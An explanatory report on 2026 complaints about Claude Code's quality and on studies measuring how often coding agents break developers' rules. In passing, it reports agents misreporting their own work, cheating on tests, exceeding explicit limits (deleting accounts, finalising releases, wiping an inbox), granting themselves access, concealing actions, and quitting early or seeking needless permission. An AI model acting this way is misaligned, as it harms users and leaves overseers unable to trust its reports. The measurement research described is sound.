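On April 2, 2026, Laurenzo opened issue 42796 in the Claude Code tracker, describing the tool in the title as unusable for complex engineering "with the Feb updates". *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports more than 2,200 reactions and 293 comments on the issue. Laurenzo's evidence was an analysis of session logs, which benvanik (2026) posted at length in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1. Claude wrote it from the logs of one developer, Ben Vanik, who was working on four projects.

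The most widely repeated figure was the number of "stop-hook violations", which rose from zero before March 8 to about 10 a day afterwards. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* described these as cases where Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission.

A stop hook is a script that Claude Code runs when the agent is about to end its turn. The script can block the stop and give Claude a reason. Vanik's script searches the agent's last message for about fifty phrases, including "pre-existing", "known issue", "good stopping point" and "should I continue". If the message contains "pre-existing", for example, the script sends Claude a message that nothing is pre-existing, according to a "golden rule" in the project's CLAUDE.md, and that Claude must investigate the failure.

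The count measures how often certain words appeared in closing messages. Some of those words are good signs that Claude was breaking one of Vanik's rules, such as the rule that sessions are unlimited. Others would trigger the hook on innocent messages, such as "I fixed the known issue" or a summary of code that keeps a user logged in until the next session. The headline total is 173, but the five categories add up to 149 and the daily figures to 176, of which 43 came on March 18.

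The count of zero before March 8 is harder to interpret. Vanik built the hook in response to the behaviour it catches and added each phrase after a specific incident, so the hook may have recorded nothing before that date because it didn't exist yet. Running the finished list of phrases over the February logs would have settled the matter, but the analysis describes no attempt to do so.

A second possibility is that Claude was simply doing more work. Vanik went from at most three sessions at a time in February to as many as ten or more in March, and the analysis reports an 80-fold rise in requests to the model. But the request figure for February can't be right. It shows 1,498 requests for 5,608 user prompts, and each prompt needs at least one request. The analysis also gives the number of edits Claude made without first reading the file, the share of all edits this represents, and the share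 of tool calls that were edits. Together these give a rough number of tool calls for each period:

| Period in 2026 | Edits without a recent read | Implied tool calls | Files read per edit | Stop-hook count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 72 (6.2%) | about 16,000 | 6.6 | 0 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 3,476 (24.2%) | about 109,000 | 2.8 | 0 |
| March 8 to 23 | 5,028 (33.7%) | about 97,000 | 2.0 | about 147 |

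By this estimate, Claude made slightly more tool calls in the middle period than in the last one, so extra work doesn't explain the jump from zero to 147. Either Claude suddenly started using these phrases, or the hook started checking for them. The second explanation is more likely because the other measures changed gradually from mid-February.

The number of files read per edit is better evidence, because it has a denominator and Vanik didn't invent the measure in response to the decline. It fell by more than half in mid-February, but Vanik describes February as a productive month in which he merged 191,000 lines of code, and he scaled up in March because it had gone so well. Either Claude's reduced reading did little harm at first, or part of the drop reflects a change in the work. For instance, if a helper agent does the reading, the main agent may edit a file without opening it.

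Hardly any of this measures rule-following directly. Vanik's CLAUDE.md is more than 5,000 words long, and the analysis lists rules that Claude had started to break, such as bans on abbreviated variable names like `buf` and `cnt`. It calls the decline measurable but gives no counts. A script could fairly easily have counted the banned names in each batch of new code and divided by the number of new variables.

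### Anthropic's reply and its post-mortem

Laurenzo suspected a setting called `redact-thinking-2026-02-12`. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the setting only hid Claude's reasoning from view and did not reduce it. Vanik's data fits this explanation. Despite the February date in its name, the setting hid no reasoning in his logs until March 5, and hid all of it from March 12. He estimated that the median length of the reasoning had already fallen by 67% in late February. He based this on the length of a string attached to each block of reasoning, which closely tracked the length of the reasoning while both were visible. After March 12, nobody outside Anthropic could check whether the two lengths were still related in this way.

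Cherny attributed the change in behaviour to two other things. Opus 4.6 had introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason at each step, and Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting, which limits that reasoning, from high to medium. He advised Laurenzo to raise the setting and closed the issue as completed. According to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a developer's blog post, she answered that her team had been using the maximum setting for some time and that it hadn't helped.

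On April 23, Anthropic published a fuller explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which gives three causes, all in the harness. The table lists them alongside the other changes that users had suspected.

| Date in 2026 | Change to Claude Code | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | Adaptive thinking with Opus 4.6 | Not among the three causes |
| March 4 to April 7 | Default effort lowered from high to medium | A cause; the wrong tradeoff |
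| March 5 to 12 | Reasoning hidden from users | A display change only |
| From March 6 | Shorter life for much of the stored context | Deliberate; not among the three causes |
| March 26 to April 10 | Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | A cause |
| April 16 to 20 | Instruction to keep answers short | A cause |

None of the three causes dates from February, and they explain very little of Laurenzo's case. If her team was already using maximum effort, the lower default didn't affect it. The caching bug began on March 26, the day after the last entry in Vanik's hook log, and the length limit took effect two weeks after she filed the issue.

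Several explanations for the February decline remain possible. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that month, so the earliest sessions in the logs may have used an older model. Adaptive thinking may also have caused the decline. Cherny examined five transcripts from a different user, whose sessions were already set to high effort, and found that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up details such as a version number. He said his team was investigating, but the post-mortem mentions neither the finding nor the outcome. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's post that compares the complaints with Anthropic's account, gives three possible reasons for the omission. The caching bug may have produced the same symptoms, the lower effort setting may have been responsible, or the adaptive thinking theory may have failed on closer inspection.

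The post's author concedes too much on another point. A user had analysed 119,866 requests and found that, from March 6, Claude Code kept most of its stored context for five minutes instead of an hour, which made long sessions use up their limits faster. The post's author later decided that the caching bug was the explanation. But that bug shipped nearly three weeks after the change, and an Anthropic employee had already confirmed that the change was intentional.

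### Which complaints were right

Users who said in March that Claude Code had become less capable were right if they were on the default setting. Users who found it forgetful when they returned to an old session were also right, because the caching bug affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic believes the bug also explains complaints that usage limits drained too quickly. The developer Willison (2026) concluded that two months of complaints had been "grounded in real problems". This is a fair summary, but it leaves out users who dated the decline to February.

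The accusation that Anthropic had secretly cut Claude's reasoning and hidden the evidence is less well supported. Anthropic again denied degrading Claude deliberately, and the logs contain no evidence to the contrary. The claim that it made the changes silently is partly right. *The Claude Code Nerf* reports that they appeared in no release notes, while Anthropic says that a message inside the product explained the lower default. Both can be true, and a user who dismissed the message would have noticed only the difference in results.

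Money could also have been a motive. Vanik's usage in March would have cost $42,121 at list prices, against a $400 subscription, and *The Claude Code Nerf* argues that vendors will always be tempted to cut back on such customers. The post puts the ratio at 122, but it is about 105. The 122 in Vanik's analysis compares March with February. List prices aren't Anthropic's costs, and Vanik was an extreme user. Anthropic says it lowered the default effort level because high effort made the program appear to freeze, and that medium effort also helped users get more out of their limits. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic's own computing costs influenced the decision.

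Neither side measured whether Claude had become worse at following rules. Anthropic's only figure is a 3% drop on one unnamed evaluation, which it traced to the length limit. It did not report what share of sessions any of the faults affected, or any result for instruction-following. Some of the complaints were about ignored rules. Tessl (2026), a company blog, relays one from a Reddit user who said that Claude had started to ignore simple instructions in the middle of a session. In *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, StanAngeloff, the developer who posted Laurenzo's issue to Hacker News, wrote that his CLAUDE.md files had been "exploding" since about mid-March as he added more and more rules. That date fits the lower default effort, but Claude also had more rules to break, in longer files, than a month earlier.

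Anthropic's difficulty in finding the faults shows that a wave of complaints reveals little on its own. It began investigating in early March and at first couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the tool reproduced the faults. Two unrelated experiments, one of them only on internal systems, were partly hiding the caching bug.

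Anthropic promised several safeguards, including a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also added guidance to its own CLAUDE.md to limit model-specific changes to the intended model. Anthropic tells customers not to rely on this kind of rule when something must happen every time.

### Earlier waves

Anthropic's September 2025 post-mortem on the wave that had begun that August gave more figures. By then the company had found three infrastructure bugs, one more than it had first confirmed. The worst sent some requests to the wrong type of server, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Many of them may have noticed nothing, because one bad answer among hundreds is easy to miss. At its peak, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Calculating these percentages requires a total count of users or requests,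 which Anthropic can evidently produce when it investigates a fault on its servers. The company also admitted that its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

That autumn, by contrast, OpenAI's Codex team investigated weeks of user complaints that the tool was getting worse and found no single large fault. It reported smaller problems, such as older hardware that gave slightly worse results and a bug that made the model switch languages in a small share of sessions. It also pointed to gradual changes in how people worked. Conversations had grown longer, and results got worse the more often a session was compacted. Since compaction can drop rules typed into the chat, a developer who moved to longer sessions could see more broken instructions even if the model and the harness hadn't changed.

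Some waves of complaints end without any finding. In the second half of 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied having made significant changes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2024 that such complaints are constant and that the models mostly don't change.

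*The Claude Code Nerf* claims that every wave of complaints against Anthropic since the summer of 2025 turned out to reflect a real bug. But the claim rests on episodes that Anthropic acknowledged, and a wave that never led to a confirmed bug would have left no post-mortem to include. If Amodei is right that people always complain, some will be complaining whenever a bug appears, and they will look vindicated even if the bug didn't cause their trouble.

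### The October 2026 instruction on games

Around October 27, 2026, users found two new sentences in the prompt that Claude Code gives Opus 5.5, telling it not to recreate a specific existing game, even under another name, but to keep building original games and games in established genres. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Limits Claude Code From Recreating Video Games*, Anthropic delivered the sentences from its servers, without a software update, and users found no local setting to turn them off. Addy Osmani of Anthropic confirmed the change on October 30 and said it was meant to prevent intellectual property infringement.

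This was much quicker than in the spring, when seven weeks passed between the lower default and the post-mortem. Users still noticed the change before Anthropic explained it, and they could not tell how often it caused refusals because the company published no figures. Some of the refusals developers reported at the time seem to have come from separate cybersecurity safeguards.

The best-documented complaint came from the operator of Conflict Simulations, a business that makes digital versions of board wargames for individual clients. Claude had done this work for months and, by the developer's account, carried on after the new sentences appeared. It began to refuse only when the developer asked whether the restriction covered these projects. The developer first described the work as licensed, then admitted that the game publishers hadn't authorised it, so Claude may have been applying the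 instruction as Anthropic intended. The case also shows that reading about a restriction can lead a user to trigger and then report it.

The version number in a bug report no longer identifies the agent's prompt. Two reports from the same build of Claude Code, one from October 20 and one from October 30, could describe agents with different instructions. Instructions can also differ between users on the same day. Fortune mentions that Anthropic tested an unrelated subscription change on about 2% of new sign-ups, and a vendor can test a prompt on a small group in the same way.

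### What the system cards cover

Vendors publish some figures on instruction-following, mostly in the system cards for new models. OpenAI's cards have reported how well a model prioritizes instructions from OpenAI and developers over conflicting user messages, and cards for its Codex models have included a test of whether the agent avoids destroying the user's work. For its Claude 4 system card, Anthropic gave the models coding tasks that they couldn't complete honestly and counted how often they cheated on the tests, with and without an instruction not to. Because these evaluations have a known number of trials, their results are more useful than any count of complaints. But each evaluation covers a handful of instructions that the vendor chose, while a developer's CLAUDE.md may contain dozens that the vendor has never seen.

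A system card also describes a model at its release, while all three causes in the April post-mortem were changes to the harness that Anthropic made weeks or months after publishing the card for Opus 4.6. Users would not have learned about the lower default effort or the caching bug from any system card.

In the reports discussed here, vendors don't disclose how often agents break the rules in customers' own instruction files, how that rate changes with the length of the file, or whether it changed after a particular update. Vendors do release rates from live traffic when they want to show that a problem is small, as Anthropic did in June for Fable 5's hidden safeguards. Being the only vendor to publish a violation rate would be risky, because customers would have no rates from rivals to compare it with.

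Vanik's analysis makes the more modest proposal that vendors track how often users type common corrections, such as "no, keep going" or "you're not done", across all sessions as an early warning of a fault. If a vendor published the weekly share of sessions that contained one, outsiders could follow the rate over time without anyone's code becoming public. Some of these corrections would not be about rules, as in Tang and colleagues' logs.

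## How often rules are broken in logged sessions and tests

Vendors keep their session logs private, but some developers publish theirs, and researchers have searched these for instructions that agents broke. Other researchers have put a rule in an instruction file, run an agent on set tasks hundreds of times and counted how often it complied. Both methods let researchers calculate a rate, though the studies count different things and divide them by different totals.

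### Broken instructions in 20,574 sessions

Tang and colleagues combined two collections of published logs. Most of their sessions, 14,789, came from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with an agent as text files in the developer's project. The researchers searched GitHub for these files on April 30, 2026 and found sessions going back to September 2024. The other 5,785 came from an early release of SWE-chat, a dataset of sessions that developers recorded with a logging tool called Entire and agreed to publish. In all, the sessions cover 1,639 repositories. About 12,200 took place in code editors such as Cursor and about 8,300 in command-line tools, mostly Claude Code.

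OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then read each session in full, because an objection in the eighth message may make sense only alongside an instruction in the third. It listed the episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer asked for or evidently meant. An episode counted only if the developer corrected the agent or objected, and GPT-5.4 had to quote the messages that showed this.

This produced 29,896 episodes, many of them unsound. When the researchers read 100, they found that GPT-5.4 often flagged conduct the developer hadn't minded, or reported work as skipped when the agent might have done it outside the visible log. They therefore had GPT-5.4 recheck whether the quotations in each episode supported the claim, and it kept 16,118 episodes (53.9%). Two human experts read a random 200 of these and confirmed 93% (95% confidence interval 89 to 96%).

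The total depends heavily on how strict this check is. With a shorter prompt that left out the list of typical errors, GPT-5.4 kept 74% of the episodes instead of 56%. The researchers read 30 of the extra episodes and judged 27 to be false. The choice of model mattered less. In the same 500 sessions, GPT-5.4 found 340 valid episodes and Claude Opus 4.8 found 362. Two people looked for missed episodes in 30 sessions and rated the coverage 1.77 out of 2 on average.

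The researchers sorted the episodes into seven kinds, and an episode could belong to more than one. The most common was breaking an explicit constraint set by the developer (38.33% of episodes), followed by misreading the developer's intent (26.95%), giving a false account of the agent's own work (22.58%) and writing faulty code (17.82%). The damage was usually slight. In 90.50% of episodes the developer lost only effort or trust, and in another 8.44% the agent did damage to the code or the system that was easy to undo.

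A constraint violation in this sense is close to a rule violation, but the category covers any instruction the developer stated literally, including many typed into the chat. For instance, agents asked for confirmation after developers had told them not to, or turned a minimal database change into a full migration. One of the researchers' examples stretches this definition. An agent repeatedly changed cloud settings in ways that deleted user accounts or threatened to, and the researchers say it should have inferred the constraint once the first loss became visible. The fault is serious, but the quoted messages contain no explicit rule from before the first deletion.

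The category probably also misses many cases where agents broke rules in instruction files. GPT-5.4 was instructed to reject any claim that depended on a file whose text did not appear in the conversation, because the agent might have followed the file correctly.

The figures have other limits whose effects are hard to estimate. The developers chose to publish their logs, so they are early adopters working on public code. They probably complain to the agent about a broken constraint more often than about a small bug, which they can fix in the editor, and this would inflate the 38.33%. Tang and colleagues did not compare models, because SpecStory does not record the model and Claude models wrote 94.9% of the labelled responses in the SWE-chat sessions.

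### A larger share and a lower rate

Constraint violations made up 49.49% of episodes in command-line tools and 32.26% in editors. This difference does not by itself show that command-line agents break constraints more often, because the share of violations can also rise when other faults become rarer. Faulty code accounted for only 8.49% of episodes in command-line tools, compared with 22.89% in editors, so all other faults together made up a larger share there.

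A rate divides violations by some measure of use. Tang and colleagues counted 0.132 episodes of any kind per user message in editors and 0.051 in command-line tools. Multiplying each figure by the share of constraint violations gives

editors: 0.132 × 0.3226 ≈ 0.043

command-line tools: 0.051 × 0.4949 ≈ 0.025.

Developers objected to a broken constraint about once every 23 messages in editors and once every 40 in command-line tools. The rate was lower in command-line tools even though broken constraints made up a larger share of episodes there. Both rates are approximate, because the share pools all episodes in a group while the per-message figure may be an average over sessions.

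Counting by session reverses the order again. The overall share of 38.33% lies between the two groups' shares at a point that implies that about 65% of the episodes came from editors. That is roughly 10,400 episodes, against 5,700 from command-line tools, and it allows an estimate per session:

| | Editors | Command-line tools |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12,231 | 8,343 |
| Constraint violations as a share of episodes | 32.26% | 49.49% |
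| Constraint violations per user message (approximate) | 0.043 | 0.025 |
| Constraint violations per session (approximate) | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Command-line sessions have more constraint violations because they are longer, with a median of five user messages compared with three in the other group. The two groups together had about 6,180 constraint episodes in 20,574 sessions, or roughly 0.30 per session. A session can contain several episodes, so the share of sessions with at least one may be lower than 30%.

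Counts of messages or sessions don't show how many times a rule applied. One message to a command-line agent may start an hour of work in which an indentation rule applies to a hundred edits, while one message in an editor may lead to a single edit. Comparing the two agents' violation rates per edit would therefore require counting the edits, because either agent could have the lower rate.

From February 2025 to April 2026, constraint violations made up a growing share of episodes, but episodes of all kinds became less frequent. On a straight-line estimate, episodes per user message fell by about 0.00026 a day, or roughly 0.12 over the whole period. Whether agents broke constraints more or less often depends on which change was proportionally larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that episodes fell from 0.16 to 0.08 per message. If the share of constraint violations rose from 30% to 45%,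 their rate would fall from 0.048 to 0.036 per message, but if the share rose from 30% to 70%, their rate would rise to 0.056. Tang and colleagues do not calculate a monthly rate for constraint violations alone, so the rising share doesn't show that agents have become more disobedient.

A change in the mix of tools may also explain some of the overall fall. Command-line sessions have fewer episodes per message and cluster in the later months, so the combined rate would have fallen even if neither group had improved. The researchers repeated the analysis of shares within each group and found that the share of constraint violations rose in both, but they describe no such check for the falling rate.

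### Pushback in SWE-chat

The SWE-chat dataset has more than tripled in size since Tang and colleagues used it. The September 2026 release, described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), has almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user messages from over 700 repositories. In its Claude Code sessions, users pushed back against the agent in 45.7% of turns, where a turn is a user's message and the agent's response to it. Including turns in which the user interrupted the agent raises the figure to 50.2%.

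Pushback is defined much more broadly than disobedience, so this figure is not evidence that agents disobey half the time. It includes any message in which the user resists, corrects or redirects the agent, even if the user is only changing the requirements mid-task. One example that Baumann and colleagues gave the labelling model is "on second thought, skip the tests". Reports that the code still crashes also count. They publish no separate figure for broken instructions.

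The labels are also noisy. To save money, the researchers used a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, which agreed with the human verdict on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. Two human annotators agreed in 85 of 90. The prompt steered the model towards labelling doubtful messages as pushback if they contained words such as "wrong" or "undo".

The 45.7% is about nine times the 0.051 episodes per message that Tang and colleagues found in command-line tools. The two studies' data overlap, so most of the gap presumably comes from their definitions. Tang and colleagues recorded one episode per breakdown, however many messages the developer spent on it, and then discarded episodes without good evidence. The overlap also means the two studies can't independently confirm each other.

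About 16% of the sessions in SWE-chat come from Entire's own repository. Entire publishes a log only alongside a commit (a saved set of changes to the code), so sessions are missing when a developer throws away everything the agent did. The dataset may therefore lack some of the worst sessions. Pushback in SWE-chat stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, which doesn't contradict the decline in the other study, whose trend starts almost a year earlier.

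### Commits checked against the projects' own rules

Both log studies rely on users to object to violations. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) avoids this by comparing agents' commits with the instruction files in the same repositories. The researchers used scripts to check whether each commit followed the instructions, and filtered out instructions that didn't apply to it. This method comes closest to measuring the violation rate that complaints are used to estimate, because it uses developers' real rules and counts how often they applied.

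On average, commits by Claude Code complied with 52.2% of the applicable instructions, those by Codex with 51.2% and those by GitHub Copilot with 66.0%. The researchers think these figures overstate compliance, since most of the scripts are permissive and any instruction the filter wrongly lets through can only raise the rate. A commit also doesn't record which commands the agent ran, so a rule like "Run `npm test` before committing" is hard to check this way.

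Non-compliance was concentrated in some instructions that agents almost never followed, which the average does not show. For instructions on the development process, mean compliance was 34.0% and the median was zero, although the gap between these and other instructions did not hold in a sensitivity check.

An average near 50% could therefore come from an agent that always follows five rules and never follows another five, rather than one that follows each rule half the time. A developer whose file included one of the ignored rules could truthfully report that the agent ignores it "every time", while a developer whose file contained only the other five would see no violations. Public reports presumably come mostly from developers whose rules are ignored.

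### Tests with a planted rule

In a controlled test, the experimenter writes the rule. For *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions with a rule telling the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. A script checked the first line of each function. Like the user on Cursor's forum who suggested testing with unusual rules, McMillan wanted behaviour that would never occur by habit. None of the 1,669 functions in sessions without an instruction file had the comment, so when it appeared in other sessions, the agent was responding to the rule.

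Most of the sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on five tasks in a small web project. McMillan varied the length of the instruction file, the position of the rule, the number of files, and whether another file contradicted the rule. None of these made a detectable difference to compliance. It was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line file, and 64.1% with a contradicting instruction and 63.7% without one.

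The result on length is in tension with Anthropic's advice to keep files under 200 lines, but doesn't refute it. McMillan lengthened the file by adding invented project text around a single, easily recognised rule, and tested nothing longer than 500 lines. The test didn't cover files that grow because a developer adds a clearer version of the same rule after every mistake, or adds forty rules that all apply to the same edit.

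The task affected compliance much more than the file did. The agent marked 84.4% of functions when it built a button and 45.1% when it rearranged an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also tended to fall as a session went on, by about 5.6% on average with each additional function, though the pattern was uneven and one task showed no steady decline. McMillan noticed this decline only while analysing the data and says somebody else should replicate it. In sessions with at least one omission, the first omission typically came at the fourth function.

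The agent explicitly acknowledged the rule in 112 of the 1,150 Sonnet sessions that included it, but 28% of the relevant functions in those 112 sessions still lacked the comment.

McMillan warns against applying the percentages elsewhere. With the same instruction file, compliance was 67.7% in the small project and 56.7% in a larger one, and Opus 4.6 reached 54.9% in the small project. Each session consisted of a single request, and the rule was trivial. An agent can break an instruction such as "never modify the schema without updating the migration" in more ways, because it first has to recognise that the instruction applies.

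*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested a similar rule, which required a set comment directly below the first line of each new or changed Python function, but varied the rule's wording instead of its layout. With Opus 5 in Claude Code on the same tasks, the share of sessions that complied ranged from 64.2% to 78.0% across four writing styles. A developer's complaint that an agent ignored a rule may therefore partly reflect how the rule was written, even if its meaning was clear.

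### Tests with many rules, and rules that require restraint

A real instruction file contains many rules at once. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark that comes closer to this, ran 12 models on 60 coding items three times each and checked every applicable rule in each run, producing 40,104 verdicts. Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of the rules, Sonnet 4.6 82.5% and Haiku 4.5 79.0%.

All 12 models did worse on rules that opposed their usual behaviour, by 5.81 points on average. When people add a rule to a file after each repeated mistake, the file fills with such rules, so agents working under it should score lower than the headline figure. The same rules also tended to be hard for all the models, so some complaints that name a particular model are probably about a rule that most models find difficult.

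Agents comply far less often with rules that require them to refuse work or hand it over to a person. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) examines open-source projects' policies on contributions made with AI. Some policies require the agent to disclose its involvement or verify its work, while others require it to refuse the work or hand it over. The researchers tested Claude Code, two versions of Codex, and the open-source harness OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 verified its work in 42% of the relevant runs and disclosed its involvement in 37%. None of the four agents ever refused the work or handed it over.

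The agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, so most of their failures to disclose or refuse were not rule violations. When the researchers quoted the rule to the agent word for word, disclosure rose to 77% for Sonnet 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5, but refusal stayed at zero for three agents and reached 10% for GPT-5.5. Failures in those runs do count as violations. A plausible explanation is that the agent's user has asked for the work that the project forbids.

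A developer can avoid relying on the model if the harness can enforce the rule, but this is seldom possible for security rules. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, compared 870 security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's built-in controls. Only about 4 to 16% had a matching control, depending on how closely it had to match. For example, Claude Code can block a particular command, but none of its built-in controls can check whether a commit contains a password.

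These percentages describe the available controls, so the 4% figure for security rules in CLAUDE.md is not a compliance rate. Yan did not test whether Claude obeys the rules. The study shows how often developers rely on the model's compliance alone, unless somebody writes a hook or another check. It also found that neither the file nor the agent indicates which rules the harness enforces, so a developer may believe a rule is enforced until the agent breaks it.

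### Why the rates differ

The results above range from 0% to 86%, and each is probably right for what it measures:

| Test | What the agent had to follow | What the researchers scored | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMillan, Sonnet 4.6 | One marker comment | Each function | About 63% |
| The same sessions | One marker comment | Sessions with every function marked | 34% |
| *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Opus 5 | One marker comment, four wordings | Sessions with every function marked | 64 to 78% |
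| *Harness-IF*, three Claude models | About 19 rules per run | Each rule | 79 to 86% |
| *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, three agents | Real rules in public projects | Each agent's commits | 51 to 66% |
| *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, four agents | Rules to refuse work or hand it over | Each run | 0% |

The choice of scoring method can nearly halve a compliance rate. In McMillan's Sonnet sessions, the agent marked about 63% of 11,637 functions. But 756 of the 1,150 sessions had at least one unmarked function, so only 34% of sessions complied in full. Either figure is a fair summary, though a vendor would probably cite the higher one and a critic the lower.

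Longer sessions give the agent more chances to fail. The Opus 5 test also required every function in a session to comply, yet its rates are about twice McMillan's 34%. Opus 5 is a newer model, but the tasks may also explain much of the difference. Three of McMillan's five tasks produced 15 or more functions per session, while the Opus 5 tasks resemble bug fixes in existing projects, which usually change only a few functions. On McMillan's two smallest tasks, which produced about one function each, Sonnet 4.6 marked 83 to 84%.

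Having more rules also leads to more violations. Runs in *Harness-IF* had about 19 applicable rules on average, so a model that follows 85.9% of them breaks two or three per run. A user who works in such a project all day would see many violations, even though the vendor could truthfully report 86% compliance.

The planted rules are unlike most rules in real files. A marker comment applies to every function, needs no judgement and leaves a trace that a script can find. In Zarzycki's census, 54.7% of repositories had rules tied to a particular moment in the work, and an agent has to recognise that moment before it can comply. Unlike most real rules, McMillan's also came with a reason. Vagueness is less of a problem, since only 3.5% of the rules in the average set were vague.

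No test here covers a long working day with several requests and one or two compactions. Studies of agents that overstep a request, such as *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), measure a related fault that can occur even when there is no written rule.

### Setting the rates beside public reports

In the earlier formula, N = S × r × d × p, a controlled test estimates r, the violation rate for one rule. Logs of pushback combine r with d, the chance that the user notices, because they record a violation only when the user notices it and tells the agent. No study has measured r, d and p for the same users and the same rules, so nobody can yet confidently estimate the violation rate from a count of complaints.

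A rough calculation suggests that few objections reach the public. Anthropic's report on Claude Code covers some 400,000 sessions, or about 57,000 a month. At about 0.34 constraint violations per session, the estimate for command-line tools, a month of those sessions would contain about 19,000 objections to a broken constraint. The Claude Code tracker received some 10,000 issues on all subjects in March 2026. If one in ten concerned a broken rule, which is a guess, those 1,000 reports would equal about 5% of the objections. The true share is probably much lower, because Anthropic presumably analysed only some of each month's sessions.

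The calculation suggests that most objections never reach the tracker, but it has weaknesses. The 0.34 comes from developers who publish their logs, and it includes broken instructions typed into the chat, which users may be less likely to report than a broken rule in CLAUDE.md.

If agents miss a simple marker in a third of functions, a single report that Claude used the wrong indentation or skipped a step in the commit process needs no special explanation, such as a faulty update or a secret change by the vendor. Most developers with a long instruction file will have had the same experience, and the one who posted may just have had time to write about it.

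The comparison is weakest for the violations that attract the most attention. No test described here measures how often an agent pushes to a protected branch or deletes a database when the instruction file forbids it. An agent that leaves a comment off 37% of functions presumably does not break those prohibitions 37% of the time. In most of the 11 episodes of hard-to-reverse damage that Tang and colleagues found, an agent exceeded an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalising a release without confirmation. Even in a study of that size, there are too few cases to show much about how the rate differs between rules. A test that provokes such damage must run in a disposable copy of the project, where the agent may behave differently.

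## Whether rising report counts mean rising violations

Developers who say that agents have become worse at following rules often point to the growing number of complaints. But by the earlier formula, N = S × r × d × p, that number could also grow because people use agents more or post complaints more readily. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, made the most careful attempt to separate these causes, using posts collected from X. The number of incidents they found per month rose almost fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026, and they compared that rise with two others to see whether people were simply complaining more. The centre uses the same method for ongoing monitoring through its Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

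### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The search of X used more than 1,000 keywords built on 175 basic terms. The list includes "disobey", "ignore" and "without permission", but also "glitch", "nonsense" and "plan", so the search returned many posts unrelated to disobedient agents. Two language models then sorted the posts. The first had instructions to keep any doubtful post, and the second, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining posts strictly from 0 to 9.

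| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the keywords | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts the first model kept | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts the second model scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Incidents left after merging duplicates | 698 | 78% |

To score 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot with clear evidence that an AI system had acted against the wishes of its user or developer, or had concealed what it was doing. An ordinary mistake also had to be the less likely explanation. A post without a transcript was supposed to score 0, even if the story was alarming.

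An agent that broke a rule in an instruction file could meet the definition, but the definition doesn't require a written rule, and the paper's examples hardly mention such files. In some examples, agents ignored commands typed into the chat, claimed to have done work they hadn't, or gave themselves unapproved access. It is therefore unknown how much of the series consists of rule violations by coding agents, and even a real rise in the total might not mean that those violations rose.

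The agreement scores given earlier, 0.70 between the two human raters and 0.77 between the model and the humans, come from 52 posts. The researchers picked these posts to include each kind of behaviour, along with some that showed none, so they are not a random sample. Opus 4.6 was the best of the nine models tested and the most consistent when scoring the same posts three times. Two raters is a common number for such checks. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) also describes a comparison of eight language models with two expert reviewers.

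A check on 52 chosen posts can show that the model broadly applies the scale correctly, but it can't test the model's main task, which was to reject 99.5% of 183,420 posts. If the model wrongly accepted only 0.2% of them, those errors would make up about 370 of the 895 posts it accepted, or 41%. To detect an error rate that small, the raters would have had to read thousands of posts. Such errors probably wouldn't explain the rise, though, because they would grow with the number of posts the model processed, which grew by a factor of only 1.7.

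Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) only just qualified, with a score of 5, while 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. A score of 5 means that the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there were some doubts about credibility. The count therefore depends a good deal on how strictly the model scores borderline cases and how much of a session people include in their screenshots. According to the model's instructions, scores of 7 to 9 should be a reliable indicator of trends over time, but only 30 incidents scored that high, about six a month, and the published rise is for all 698.

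Merging duplicates mattered most for the story of the researcher whose inbox OpenClaw wiped, which accounted for 112 of the 895 posts and would otherwise have counted as 112 incidents. The method first groups posts with similar wording. It then joins groups that involve the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their wording overlaps at least a little. It sometimes joins separate events. For example, it treated six cases of Claude deleting data as one, which a later review split up. The paper describes that review as manual, although its software list names Claude Opus 4.6 for the step. The review covered only groups of three or more posts. The method is more likely to join separate events when there are many posts about one product, so any remaining errors probably make the rise look smaller than it was.

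### A fivefold rise and two baselines

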